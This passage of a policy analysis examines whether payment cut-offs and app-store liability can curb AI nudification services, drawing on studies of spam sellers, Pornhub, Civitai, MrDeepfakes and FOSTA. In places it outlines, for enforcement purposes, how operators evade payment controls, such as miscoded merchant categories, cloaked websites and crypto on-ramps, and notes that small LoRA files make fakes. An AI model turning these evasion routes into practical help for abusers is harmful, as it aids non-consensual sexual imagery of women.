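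Read literally, these rules already exclude nudify sites. A nudified picture depicts a real woman, even though AI has altered it, so the site would need her consent. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 nudification websites and found none that verified consent. Ten did not require it even in their terms of service. Seven of the 20 nevertheless offered to take credit cards. Any banks handling those payments either didn't know what the sites sold or didn't apply the rules.

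Mastercard has since tightened its checks on new merchants. Since July 2026, acquirers have had to scan a merchant's website before the merchant takes its first payment, looking for signs that it is processing sales for a hidden business, according to a blog post by the payment company Cartis Payments, *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* They must also investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours. But Mastercard designed the programme to catch scams, and one of the warning signs is a fraud report from a customer's bank. Customers of nudify apps have no fraud to report if they receive the images they paid for, and may be too embarrassed to complain if they don't.

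### Drugs and software sold through spam

The best measurements of payment cut-offs come from studies of sellers who advertised counterfeit drugs and pirated software through spam. In 2011, a group of computer scientists found that just three acquiring banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam they studied. They suspected that a bank would be much harder to replace than a web address. A new address cost a few dollars and took minutes to set up, while a new bank could take weeks to find. Losing the old bank could also cost a seller hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months as security against refunds and fines.

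In June 2011, Visa raised its fines and named unlawful drug sales and counterfeits as examples of what banks must not process. Brand owners began buying from the sellers and reporting them to the card networks, which could trace each purchase to the seller's bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested the effects by following 25 drug-selling and 15 software-selling operations over two years. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and their card issuers told them who processed each payment. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints.

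Nearly all the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers ordered from a seller whose account was no longer in use, depending on whether that account had drawn a complaint.

| | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Order processed at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
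| Order processed at a new bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. Drug sellers' orders were no more likely to fail after a complaint than without one, so there is no clear sign that complaints drove those sellers out of business. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop filling orders after a complaint, though the 38% represents only six accounts.

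McCoy and colleagues have better evidence from the sellers. A large software manufacturer had targeted every operation selling pirated software and reported each new account as it appeared. By the end of 2011, people in the trade were writing on Russian-language forums that all of the software operations had closed. That was nearly true, but two kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products and selling software from companies that had not complained. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough, and their trade was larger and more profitable.

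Drug sellers that stayed in business lost customers and took bigger risks. Some demanded photo identification to keep out test buyers, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders were completed. Others disguised their sales from banks by using the wrong category code, such as the one for groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of drug payments carried a wrong code in 2010, rising to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success.

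The software campaign therefore achieved closure, at least while it lasted, while the drug campaign mostly raised sellers' costs. The researchers measured whether their own orders succeeded, not total sales, so they could not tell how many customers found another seller.

### Pornhub in 2020

Pornhub was a different kind of target because it had a large lawful business. On 4 December 2020 the New York Times described videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Four days later, Pornhub said only verified users could upload. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site on 10 December, and on 14 December Pornhub took down every video from unverified users. Its collection fell from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million.

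The card networks probably sped up the deletion. But publicity and the threat of lawsuits also put pressure on Pornhub, which had started to tighten its rules before the networks acted. Most visitors watched free videos paid for by advertising, and Pornhub remained one of the most visited websites in the world. The networks did not cut off its advertising business until August 2022, after a judge allowed Serena Fleites's claim against Visa to proceed.

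Performers bore much of the burden. Models who had sold clips and subscriptions by card had to accept cryptocurrency or move to other sites, even though they had already verified their identities. Deleting the videos removed lawful material along with the abuse. No study seems to have measured how much of the abusive material reappeared on other sites.

Pornhub could remove most of its videos and still have a business. A site that sells only nudification couldn't survive by limiting itself to consensual images, because few of its customers could show that the woman in the picture had consented. Payment pressure might therefore reform a general image editor, but a dedicated nudify site would have to close or evade the rules.

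### Civitai in 2025

The model-sharing site Civitai had enough lawful users to do what Pornhub did. In May 2025 it lost its card processor, which objected to explicit AI-generated images in general, not only those of real people. Civitai banned AI models depicting real people the same month. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) link the site's policy changes to the scrutiny it expected under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the processor was probably not the only cause. They also report that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its processor.

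The processor objected to more than nonconsensual images, as processors did two months later in the dispute over adult games on Steam and itch.io. Civitai removed the models most useful for abusing real people but kept other explicit material, and it lost ordinary card payments. The site survived, but its business suffered whether or not its remaining content hurt anyone.

Users moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face and also passed copies around on forums. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan thread devoted to sexual fakes. Mentions of models and other tools briefly spiked in July and August 2025, which they treat as possible displacement from Civitai. But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the spike can't be compared with mentions before the ban.

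In one comment from July, a user wrote that since Civitai's ban, people had to make new celebrity models privately, and that models of two particular women could not be found. For that user at least, the ban had made abuse harder but not impossible.

### How nudify sites get paid

Seventeen of the 20 websites in the 2024 study listed cryptocurrency as a payment option, so they could have kept collecting money if every mainstream payment company had refused them. The other three would have had no way to collect it. Five of the 17 listed only cryptocurrency. Eight of the 20 sites listed PayPal, and two used Patreon, a service for paying creators. The researchers read the payment pages but bought nothing, so some of the listed methods may not have worked.

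Four of the sites gave customers an extra discount of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency. This suggests that many customers would rather use a card, and that operators will give up a fair amount of revenue to avoid high fees or the risk of losing an account. A site that could take only cryptocurrency would probably lose some of those customers.

Prices leave little room for card fees on small sales. On the cheapest paid plans, pictures averaged 31 cents each and ranged from 6 cents to $1. At the time of the spam study, processors for high-risk merchants charged up to $2 per transaction. A fee that high would exceed the price of a single picture, so it makes more sense for sites to sell subscriptions and packs of credits. Once a customer has bought a pack, the operator has the money even if the bank closes the account the next day.

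By 2025 some operators had found ways to take card payments indirectly. Lakatos found sites in his sample of 85 that accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Coinbase and Mercuryo are cryptocurrency companies. If a customer uses a card to buy cryptocurrency and the nudify site receives the coins, the customer's bank sees a purchase from the cryptocurrency company. The site needs no merchant account of its own, so an acquirer has no account to close, and the cryptocurrency company is in the best position to stop the payment.

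Operators who want an ordinary account can hide behind a different business, as the software seller did with the car rental agency. Patane found signs that some already cloak the websites they advertise on Facebook, and the same technique could get a site past an acquirer's scan. A card network would then have to buy from the real service and check whose name is on the charge.

Sellers on Telegram don't need a website. The customer sends a photograph to a bot, an automated account that returns a nudified version in exchange for credits. Medeiros and colleagues found Reddit users discussing one such bot that had vanished in October 2025. A customer who had lost money on unused credits asked whether it would come back, and someone replied with a link to a competitor. The closure may have delayed the customer by only a few minutes.

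### Paying customers to recruit

Nudify services also reward people for bringing in customers, much as the spam operations did. Spam marketers typically earned a 40% commission on drug sales. Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed a rate paid between 25% and 50%. At least three could pay affiliates in cryptocurrency. Five sites had a simpler scheme that gave users two or three free pictures for referring a friend.

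These rewards fund a lot of advertising outside ad platforms. Patane found affiliates planting promotional documents on university and government websites so that the documents would rank well on Google, and 25 YouTube channels offering discount codes or modified versions of undressing apps. Medeiros and colleagues searched 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images. They found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of those contained a referral link. One post about a Telegram bot attracted 380 replies containing their own links.

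A payment company can't block a reward of free credits, because the reward involves no payment. But the operator can afford to give credits away only if some of the new users pay, and affiliates won't work for a service that can't collect revenue to share with them. When one software operation lost its bank in 2011, it told its marketers to send their traffic elsewhere while it looked for a new bank.

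One nudify app was the most mentioned on the six Reddit forums until October 2025, when its owner changed the terms of service to allow the owner to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Many of the app's promoters apparently stopped once they had nothing to gain. However, some users moved to other apps, so the total amount of abuse may have changed much less.

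### Displacement after MrDeepfakes

The best study of whether abuse moves elsewhere after a shutdown covers the sharing of sexual fakes, not payment for them. The website MrDeepfakes lost its service provider and shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied subsequent posting on 4chan and two unnamed websites. They used a method called synthetic control, which takes posting in ordinary pornography sections to estimate how active the sections for sexual fakes would have been if neither event had occurred.

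| Site | Section | Change in posts per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Fakes, AI and deepfakes | 737 more than expected |
| Website B | AI-generated | 103 more than expected |
| Website B | Fakes | No significant change |
| Website B | Celebrities | No significant change |
| 4chan | Adult requests | 3,294 more than expected |

In a sample of 1,000 threads on the 4chan board, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, classmate or colleague. The results are consistent with users moving elsewhere after the closure, but activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either the closure or the new law, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. The study also can't separate the effects of the two events.

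MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week. The extra posts on Website A alone were more than five times that number. A post may contain a finished video on one site and only a link on another, so the higher count doesn't prove that abuse increased. But there is little sign that closing the best-known site reduced the amount of material people shared elsewhere.

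The MrDeepfakes case is a hard test of payment cut-offs for two reasons. Its visitors could share pictures on other sites for free, while a nudify customer has to find another service that will make the picture. Its users were also committed enough to belong to a community, and someone who tries a nudify app once, out of curiosity or spite, may be easier to discourage.

### Teenagers and casual users

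Many teenagers fit that description, and many have no credit card or cryptocurrency of their own. In a George Mason University survey of 557 US teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims, Claims Journal reports. The share who said they had been victims is far above the 6% in Thorn's 2025 survey. Differences in sampling or wording could explain much of the gap, but neither result suggests that the tools are hard to get.

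A payment barrier might deter even the teenagers who bypass ads and app stores, because it applies no matter how a customer finds the app. The published results don't show how many of the teenagers paid, how they paid, or whether they would have stopped if their card had been declined.

Free samples only slightly weaken the payment barrier. Eight of the 20 sites in the 2024 study offered free nudified pictures, but blurred them or covered them with a large watermark until the customer paid. A blurred fake can still humiliate someone, and a friend with an account can make a clear one. Users can also avoid paying by earning referral credits. Even so, a teenager who can't pay will usually get fewer and worse pictures than one who can.

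### Free tools

People with some technical skill can download an image model and run it on their own computer, without using a nudify site, payment processor, app store or ad platform. To depict a particular person, they add a LoRA, a small file that adapts the model to a new subject and can be trained on as few as 20 photographs. Medeiros and colleagues found guides on 4chan with links to 156 of these files, which targeted 141 famous women and no men. One user described making LoRAs of every girl he knew.

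Cutting off payments would have almost no effect on members of the 4chan thread, because they already preferred free tools. Three-quarters of their requests for tools or guidance were about making images independently. About 90% of reactions to a shared LoRA were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative.

Beginners had a harder time. Of 17,702 requests for someone else to make a picture, only 62 (0.4%) received one in reply. The software that classified the comments missed some replies, so the true share is probably higher, but asking strangers was clearly a poor substitute for paying a service. Learning to make fakes also took help. Of the 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study after first taking part in other ways, 40 had earlier exchanged messages with someone who taught the techniques.

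Free tools therefore make a payment cut-off less effective, but not pointless. A customer who could have made a picture for 31 cents in a few clicks would instead need a guide, a suitable computer and the patience to learn. Many people other than the most determined abusers would probably give up, though nobody has measured how many. Free tools are also becoming easier to use, so the barrier may shrink.

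### A sustained campaign against nudify sites

The sellers of pirated software closed because one company kept reporting them, and nudify sites have no obvious equivalent of that company. Victims are badly placed to file complaints because a woman usually can't tell which service made a picture of her, whereas a software manufacturer can recognise its own product on a pirate site. A card network, prosecutor or watchdog would have to make the test purchases instead, using AI-generated photographs.

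Making a $20 test purchase from each of 85 sites every month would cost about $20,000 a year, plus staff. Mastercard or Visa could identify the acquirer from the payment record and see whether the site had disguised its business. If the merchant was a cryptocurrency company, the network could require it to stop sending coins to the nudify site. The networks could repeat the test whenever a site found a new bank, as repeated testing made the software campaign work. A British court order could force several payment companies to drop the same site at once, but Ofcom has not yet obtained one.

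Even then, closure would be less likely than it was for the software sellers. In 2011 few buyers of pirated software knew how to use Bitcoin, whereas most nudify sites now accept cryptocurrency. A small operator using someone else's merchant account may also have much less money held back at a bank. On present evidence, the most likely result is that some marginal sites close and the rest continue with higher costs and fewer casual customers, while committed users switch to cryptocurrency or free tools.

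A card network could test this by cutting off a group of sites on different dates and letting researchers track visits to those sites and their competitors. Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, so researchers who identified the sites' wallets could also measure how much of the lost card revenue the sites recovered in cryptocurrency. If total visits returned to their old level within a few weeks and cryptocurrency payments made up for the lost card revenue, the cut-off would have done little more than move users to other sites or payment methods.

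## Would liability cause too much removal?

Dropping a doubtful app or merchant is often cheaper than investigating it, so companies made liable for nudify apps might also drop photo editors and lawful adult businesses. Economists and legal scholars have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s. Few deny that it exists, but they disagree about whether it justifies immunity or only a better-designed rule.

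### Conditions for making a gatekeeper liable

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented someone else's misconduct. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants, who can often stop a fraud by refusing to work on it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter the wrongdoers themselves.
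- Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it.
- They can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who have to put up with a suspicious accountant.

Nudify apps meet the first two conditions fairly easily, since many developers are out of reach and the intermediaries earn money from them. Apple fits the third best because most iPhone users have nowhere else to get apps, while card networks fit it less well now that most nudify sites take cryptocurrency. Whether the fourth is met depends on the app. Kraakman distinguished a bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, from a chaperone, who watches a client closely over time. A store can act as a bouncer to reject an app with a button for undressing people.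 It has to act as a chaperone to catch an app that changes after approval, which costs more and intrudes further on honest developers.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, reach similar conclusions about internet providers and computer viruses. They use the example of a retailer's delivery van. The law need not make the retailer liable if the driver can pay for any accident, because the two will agree on who inspects the van. But if the driver has no money, the retailer can leave him liable, and an injured pedestrian gets nothing. Most nudify developers, like the second driver, cannot pay for the harm they cause.

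Lichtman and Posner would then ask whether the other company can detect or deter the wrong. Even if it can, liability may be a mistake. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring everybody's calling patterns, but that would invade their privacy and block many legitimate calls.

Economists often ask who the "least-cost avoider" is, meaning the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* points out that the law often holds intermediaries accountable for this reason. It treats Section 230 as an exception to the normal rule. For an app with a visible undressing tool, the least-cost avoider is probably the store, which already reviews the app. For a website, it may be the acquirer, which already checks the merchant.

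### Hua and Spier's model

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) work out how much liability a platform should bear. In their model, a platform connects users with safe firms and harmful firms, and charges every firm the same price per interaction. Harmful firms gain more from an interaction than safe ones do, but the harm they are likely to cause outweighs the gain. The platform can't tell the firms apart at first. It can raise its price or pay for audits that find and block some of the harmful firms.

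If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and there is no need to hold the platform liable. If firms can pay little or nothing, charging them more to use the platform doesn't keep harmful firms out, because the safe firms earn less and would leave first. Only audits work in that case, and a platform without liability won't run them because each harmful firm is a paying customer.

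In that situation the best level of liability is positive but usually below the full harm. In an example with invented numbers, a harmful firm gains 100 from an interaction and has a 50% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A safe firm gains 50, so the platform charges every firm 50. Blocking the harmful firm prevents expected harm of 500 but eliminates the firm's gain of 100, so society is 400 better off. A platform liable for the full 1,000 would avoid expected liability of 500 and lose only its fee of 50. Its gain of 450 would be larger than society's, so it would spend too much on audits. With liability of 900, the platform would gain 400, the same as society.

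The reduction from 1,000 to 900 depends on counting the harmful firm's gain as a benefit to society. Many people would refuse to count what a developer earns from an app that makes fake nude images of women. Without that gain, blocking the firm is worth 500 to society, and even full liability gives the platform slightly too little incentive to block it.

The model is less useful on over-removal. In its main version, audits never block a safe firm by mistake. When Hua and Spier allow for mistakes, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because a platform that loses fees by blocking safe firms audits too little. But in their model the platform's price takes all of a safe firm's gain and users get nothing from the interaction, so only the platform loses when it blocks a safe firm. An app store takes only a commission, so customers and developers, who keep the rest of the value,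 also lose when it removes a safe app.

Hua and Spier also consider shopping platforms, where customers can refuse to buy. Wary customers pay less, so the platform has some reason to keep bad sellers out even without liability. This incentive doesn't protect a woman whose picture is nudified, because she isn't the customer. When sellers can pay very little in damages, Hua and Spier would put some liability on the platform if much of the harm falls on bystanders, or on customers who underestimate it, such as children. The second group matters for companion chatbots.

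### Why a liable store removes too much

The usual explanation for over-removal comes from the law professor Assaf Hamdani. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, he worried that internet providers would exclude too many users because they don't receive the full value of what those users do online. The same reasoning applies to an app store.

Suppose a store earns m from an app, while the developer and customers gain v. The app is abusive with probability q, in which case it causes harm H. Keeping the app is worthwhile for society if m + v > qH. A store that has to pay L whenever an app proves abusive will keep it only if m > qL, because the store receives none of v.

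Let m = 30, v = 170 and H = 1,000. Society should keep the app as long as the risk is below 20%, but a store that pays for all the harm will drop it once the risk passes 3%. An app with a 10% risk brings 200 in benefits and 100 in expected harm, for a net gain of 100. The store removes it because it expects to lose 70 on it.

Setting the store's liability, L, at 150 restores the 20% cut-off. In general, L = H × m / (m + v), so the store should pay the same share of the harm as it receives of the value, here 15%. With no liability, the store would profit from keeping an app it knew was abusive, and only its reputation or conscience would give it a reason to remove the app.

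The problem is much worse for a card network. If the network earns 1 from a merchant and everyone else gains 199, full liability makes it drop the merchant when the risk of harm is only 0.1%. Reducing the liability to 5 restores the 20% cut-off. A damages award large enough to make Apple test an app could make Visa abandon the whole line of business.

Lichtman and Posner accept that providers ignore benefits to other people, but they would subsidise the useful activity rather than lower liability. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, and nobody suggests rewarding them by suspending the health code. They add that viruses drive people off the internet just as higher prices do. The subsidy argument is hard to apply to app stores, since few legislatures would want to pay Apple to keep photo editors in its store. A subsidy for independent testing might be easier to defend.

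Spier and Van Loo (2025) also reject a broad shield. They argue that its defenders rely on outdated economics, which overlooks how platforms profit from bad actors and how cheaply platforms can now monitor them with software. The strength of the monitoring argument depends on the software's accuracy.

Lower liability also weakens the store's reason to find out what an app does. The table extends the example to a perfect test of an app with a 10% risk.

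| | Keeps an untested app if the risk is below | Most it would be worth paying for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 20% | 80 |
| Store with no liability | Any level | 0 |
| Store with liability of 150 | 20% | 12 |
| Store with full liability of 1,000 | 3% | 27 |

Testing raises the app's expected value to society from 100 to 180 (a 90% chance of keeping benefits of 200), so it is worth 80. The fully liable store would otherwise remove the app and earn nothing, so it would pay up to 27 for a test that gives it a 90% chance of keeping its 30. The store with liability of 150 already expects to make 15 without testing, so it would pay only 12. No single level of liability leads the store to decide correctly both whether to keep the app and whether to test it, which is a good reason to require the test directly.

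### The arithmetic of false alarms

When abusive apps are rare, even a good test can flag more innocent apps than abusive ones. Suppose a store has 100,000 apps, of which 400 are abusive, and an automated check catches 90% of the abusive apps and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The check would flag 360 abusive apps and 1,992 innocent ones.

| | Abusive apps | Innocent apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
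| Flagged | 360 | 1,992 | 2,352 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 97,608 | 97,648 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged apps are abusive. In the earlier example, society's cut-off was 20%, so removing every flagged app would do more harm than good. A fully liable store would remove them all anyway, because 15% is far above its own cut-off of 3%.

Human reviewers can fix much of this. If they judge 95% of the flagged apps correctly, the store removes 342 abusive apps and about 100 innocent ones. An app they clear has less than a 1% chance of being abusive, which is low enough for even a fully liable store to keep it. At an hour per app, the reviews would take one person a little over a year, which only a small store would find expensive.

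An app named in a credible notice is more likely to be abusive, even before anyone tests it. If victims and prosecutors name 100 apps and are right about half of them, the same automated check would flag 45 abusive apps and one innocent one. The benefit disappears if rivals and people with baseless complaints can send notices too, because the store would again be searching for a few bad apps among many good ones.

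Appeals would only partly solve this problem. A developer has to know about the removal, understand the reason and have the patience to fight it, and many small developers will give up. If half of the 1,992 innocent developers appealed and 80% of those won, about 1,200 innocent apps would stay out of the store. The store also has the same incentives on appeal, since it still pays if it restores an abusive app and pays nothing if it wrongly rejects an innocent one.

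*Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) objects that European regulators push companies to remove bad material on a large scale, but leave people who lose good material to argue their cases one by one. The post calls for equally strong incentives against over-removal. For app stores, an outside body could decide appeals, and a store that restored an app on its decision could be protected from liability for that app. A fine for a high rate of wrongful removals would go further, although Apple might challenge it as interference with its choice of apps.

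### Designing a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. American copyright law offers one to online services that respond to notices. Lichtman and Posner note that Section 230's protection, by contrast, doesn't explicitly depend on taking any precautions.

Card networks need this protection most. In the example, the chance that a reviewed app was abusive was just under 1%, about nine times the network's cut-off of 0.1%. A fully liable network would therefore drop the developer even after a careful review. If the review protected the network from liability, the network could keep the developer as a customer.

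The required steps must be demanding enough to matter. *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018) uses a simple economic model of copyright to show that minimal liability favours platforms that carry infringing material. This suggests that a store with strict reviews could lose developers to a careless competitor if both had the same protection. A company may also do very little when nobody sets a minimum, as Cox's 13 warnings and sanctions show.

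A safe harbour for app stores could require them to:

- test every app that edits uploaded pictures of people, using a standard set of AI-generated photographs of men and women with different skin colours
- repeat the test after major updates and at random times, from ordinary accounts
- investigate valid notices within a fixed period and look for other apps from the same developer
- give developers a reason for each removal and a quick retest after a fix

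A store that knew an app was abusive and kept selling it should lose the protection even if the app had passed every test. The standard for acquirers would use test purchases and checks on who owns the merchant instead of the photographs. A regulator or independent auditor should sample both the apps a store keeps and the apps it removes, since a store could otherwise meet the standard by rejecting everything.

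This arrangement resembles a negligence rule, under which careful companies don't have to pay damages. Hua and Spier (2023) find in *Platform Safety* that negligence and strict liability both lead to efficient precautions when a platform charges consumers. Protecting careful companies from liability therefore need not weaken their precautions. But the result doesn't directly cover a service like Facebook, which most people use for free.

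Detailed steps can go out of date quickly. A developer who knows the standard photographs could program an app to refuse only those, so the auditor would have to keep changing them. Courts could instead decide case by case what was reasonable, but small companies would face long lawsuits. To address this, *Who Moderates the Moderators?* proposes making immunity depend on taking reasonable steps and adding procedural limits on weak lawsuits.

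### Purpose-built and dual-use apps

L differs greatly between the two kinds of app. A purpose-built nudify app has almost no lawful value to its customers. If v is taken as zero, L equals H, so the store should pay for all the harm. Over-removal is hardly a concern, because such an app is easy to tell from an ordinary photo editor. A few customers may want to undress pictures of themselves, but they could use a tool that verifies who is in the picture.

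A dual-use app has large benefits, which heavy liability threatens. Rather than remove the app or keep it unchanged, a store would do better to ask the developer for a filter that stops it from generating nude images of people in uploaded photographs. If the filter prevented most of the abuse and cost little, it would preserve the app's benefits and most of the protection for victims. The store could suspend sales until the app passed a test, and remove it if the developer refused or the filter kept failing.

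About 70% of the apps in the face-swap study failed every test, so a store that was liable for whatever users did with them might ban face-swapping altogether. Requiring a filter instead would still allow the harmless uses. The 70% measures what the apps can do, not how often people abuse them, so it shouldn't be used as q in the formula.

Liability for dual-use apps should therefore depend mainly on whether the store tested them and acted on the results. Strict liability is easier to defend for apps that openly offer to undress people, provided the law defines such apps narrowly enough for stores to recognise them.

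### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA is the closest real test of these predictions. The 2018 law opened websites to some sex-trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution. Operators can be sentenced to up to 25 years in prison if their site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if they recklessly disregard the fact that they are contributing to sex trafficking.

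Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of those ads were from people looking for dates, not selling sex. The decision closely fits the incentive model, because personal ads earned the company little or nothing, users received nearly all the value, and the possible penalty was enormous.

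Later effects are harder to attribute because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), the official review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the two events. Craigslist's closure is useful evidence partly because it came before the seizure.

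Prosecutors rarely used the new crime. As of March 2021, the GAO had found one case with the aggravated charge, against the owner of cityxguide.com. In an earlier case under the basic offence, the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. Justice Department officials said that the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked well. Prosecutors brought at least 11 federal cases against operators of such sites between 2014 and 2020, most of which relied on those older laws.

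By then, no court had awarded victims restitution or damages under the new criminal provision, and a judge had dismissed the one civil claim the GAO found. The GAO did not count claims under the older trafficking statute, which FOSTA had partly exempted from Section 230, so its review can't show how much victims recovered because of FOSTA as a whole.

Many of the remaining sites moved their servers and domain registrations overseas, mainly to Europe. Others closed or left the US market, and buyers and sellers spread out across smaller sites, review boards, "sugar dating" services and social media. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by the GAO, the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while foreign sites could ignore them or make investigators wait months or years.

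Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021) describes advocates' argument that FOSTA harmed sex workers and chilled lawful speech. In surveys by sex workers' organisations, many respondents reported lower incomes and more danger after losing the sites they had used to advertise and to screen clients. These surveys didn't use random samples, and, as with the GAO's evidence, it is hard to separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure. The New Republic calls the law a "miserable failure" at protecting people. The GAO's evidence supports that verdict on the number of prosecutions, but it can't show how much trafficking would have occurred without the law.

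FOSTA's wording probably made the withdrawal worse. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) devotes separate sections to the state of mind the crime requires and to the meaning of "promote or facilitate". A cautious website owner would have needed to understand both. In 2023, five years after Craigslist closed its personal ads, a federal appeals court read "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as covering aiding and abetting but not general advocacy or advice.

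A law on nudify apps could avoid some of these problems. Removing a dedicated undressing tool doesn't deprive anyone of a safer way to work, and Apple and Visa can't escape American law by moving a server. But a broad ban on "facilitating" sexual deepfakes could lead these companies to drop image editors as readily as Craigslist dropped its personal ads. Nudify developers could also move to payment companies that don't answer subpoenas. The law could require processors to preserve a merchant's identity and payment records before closing its account, so that investigators could still trace the operator.
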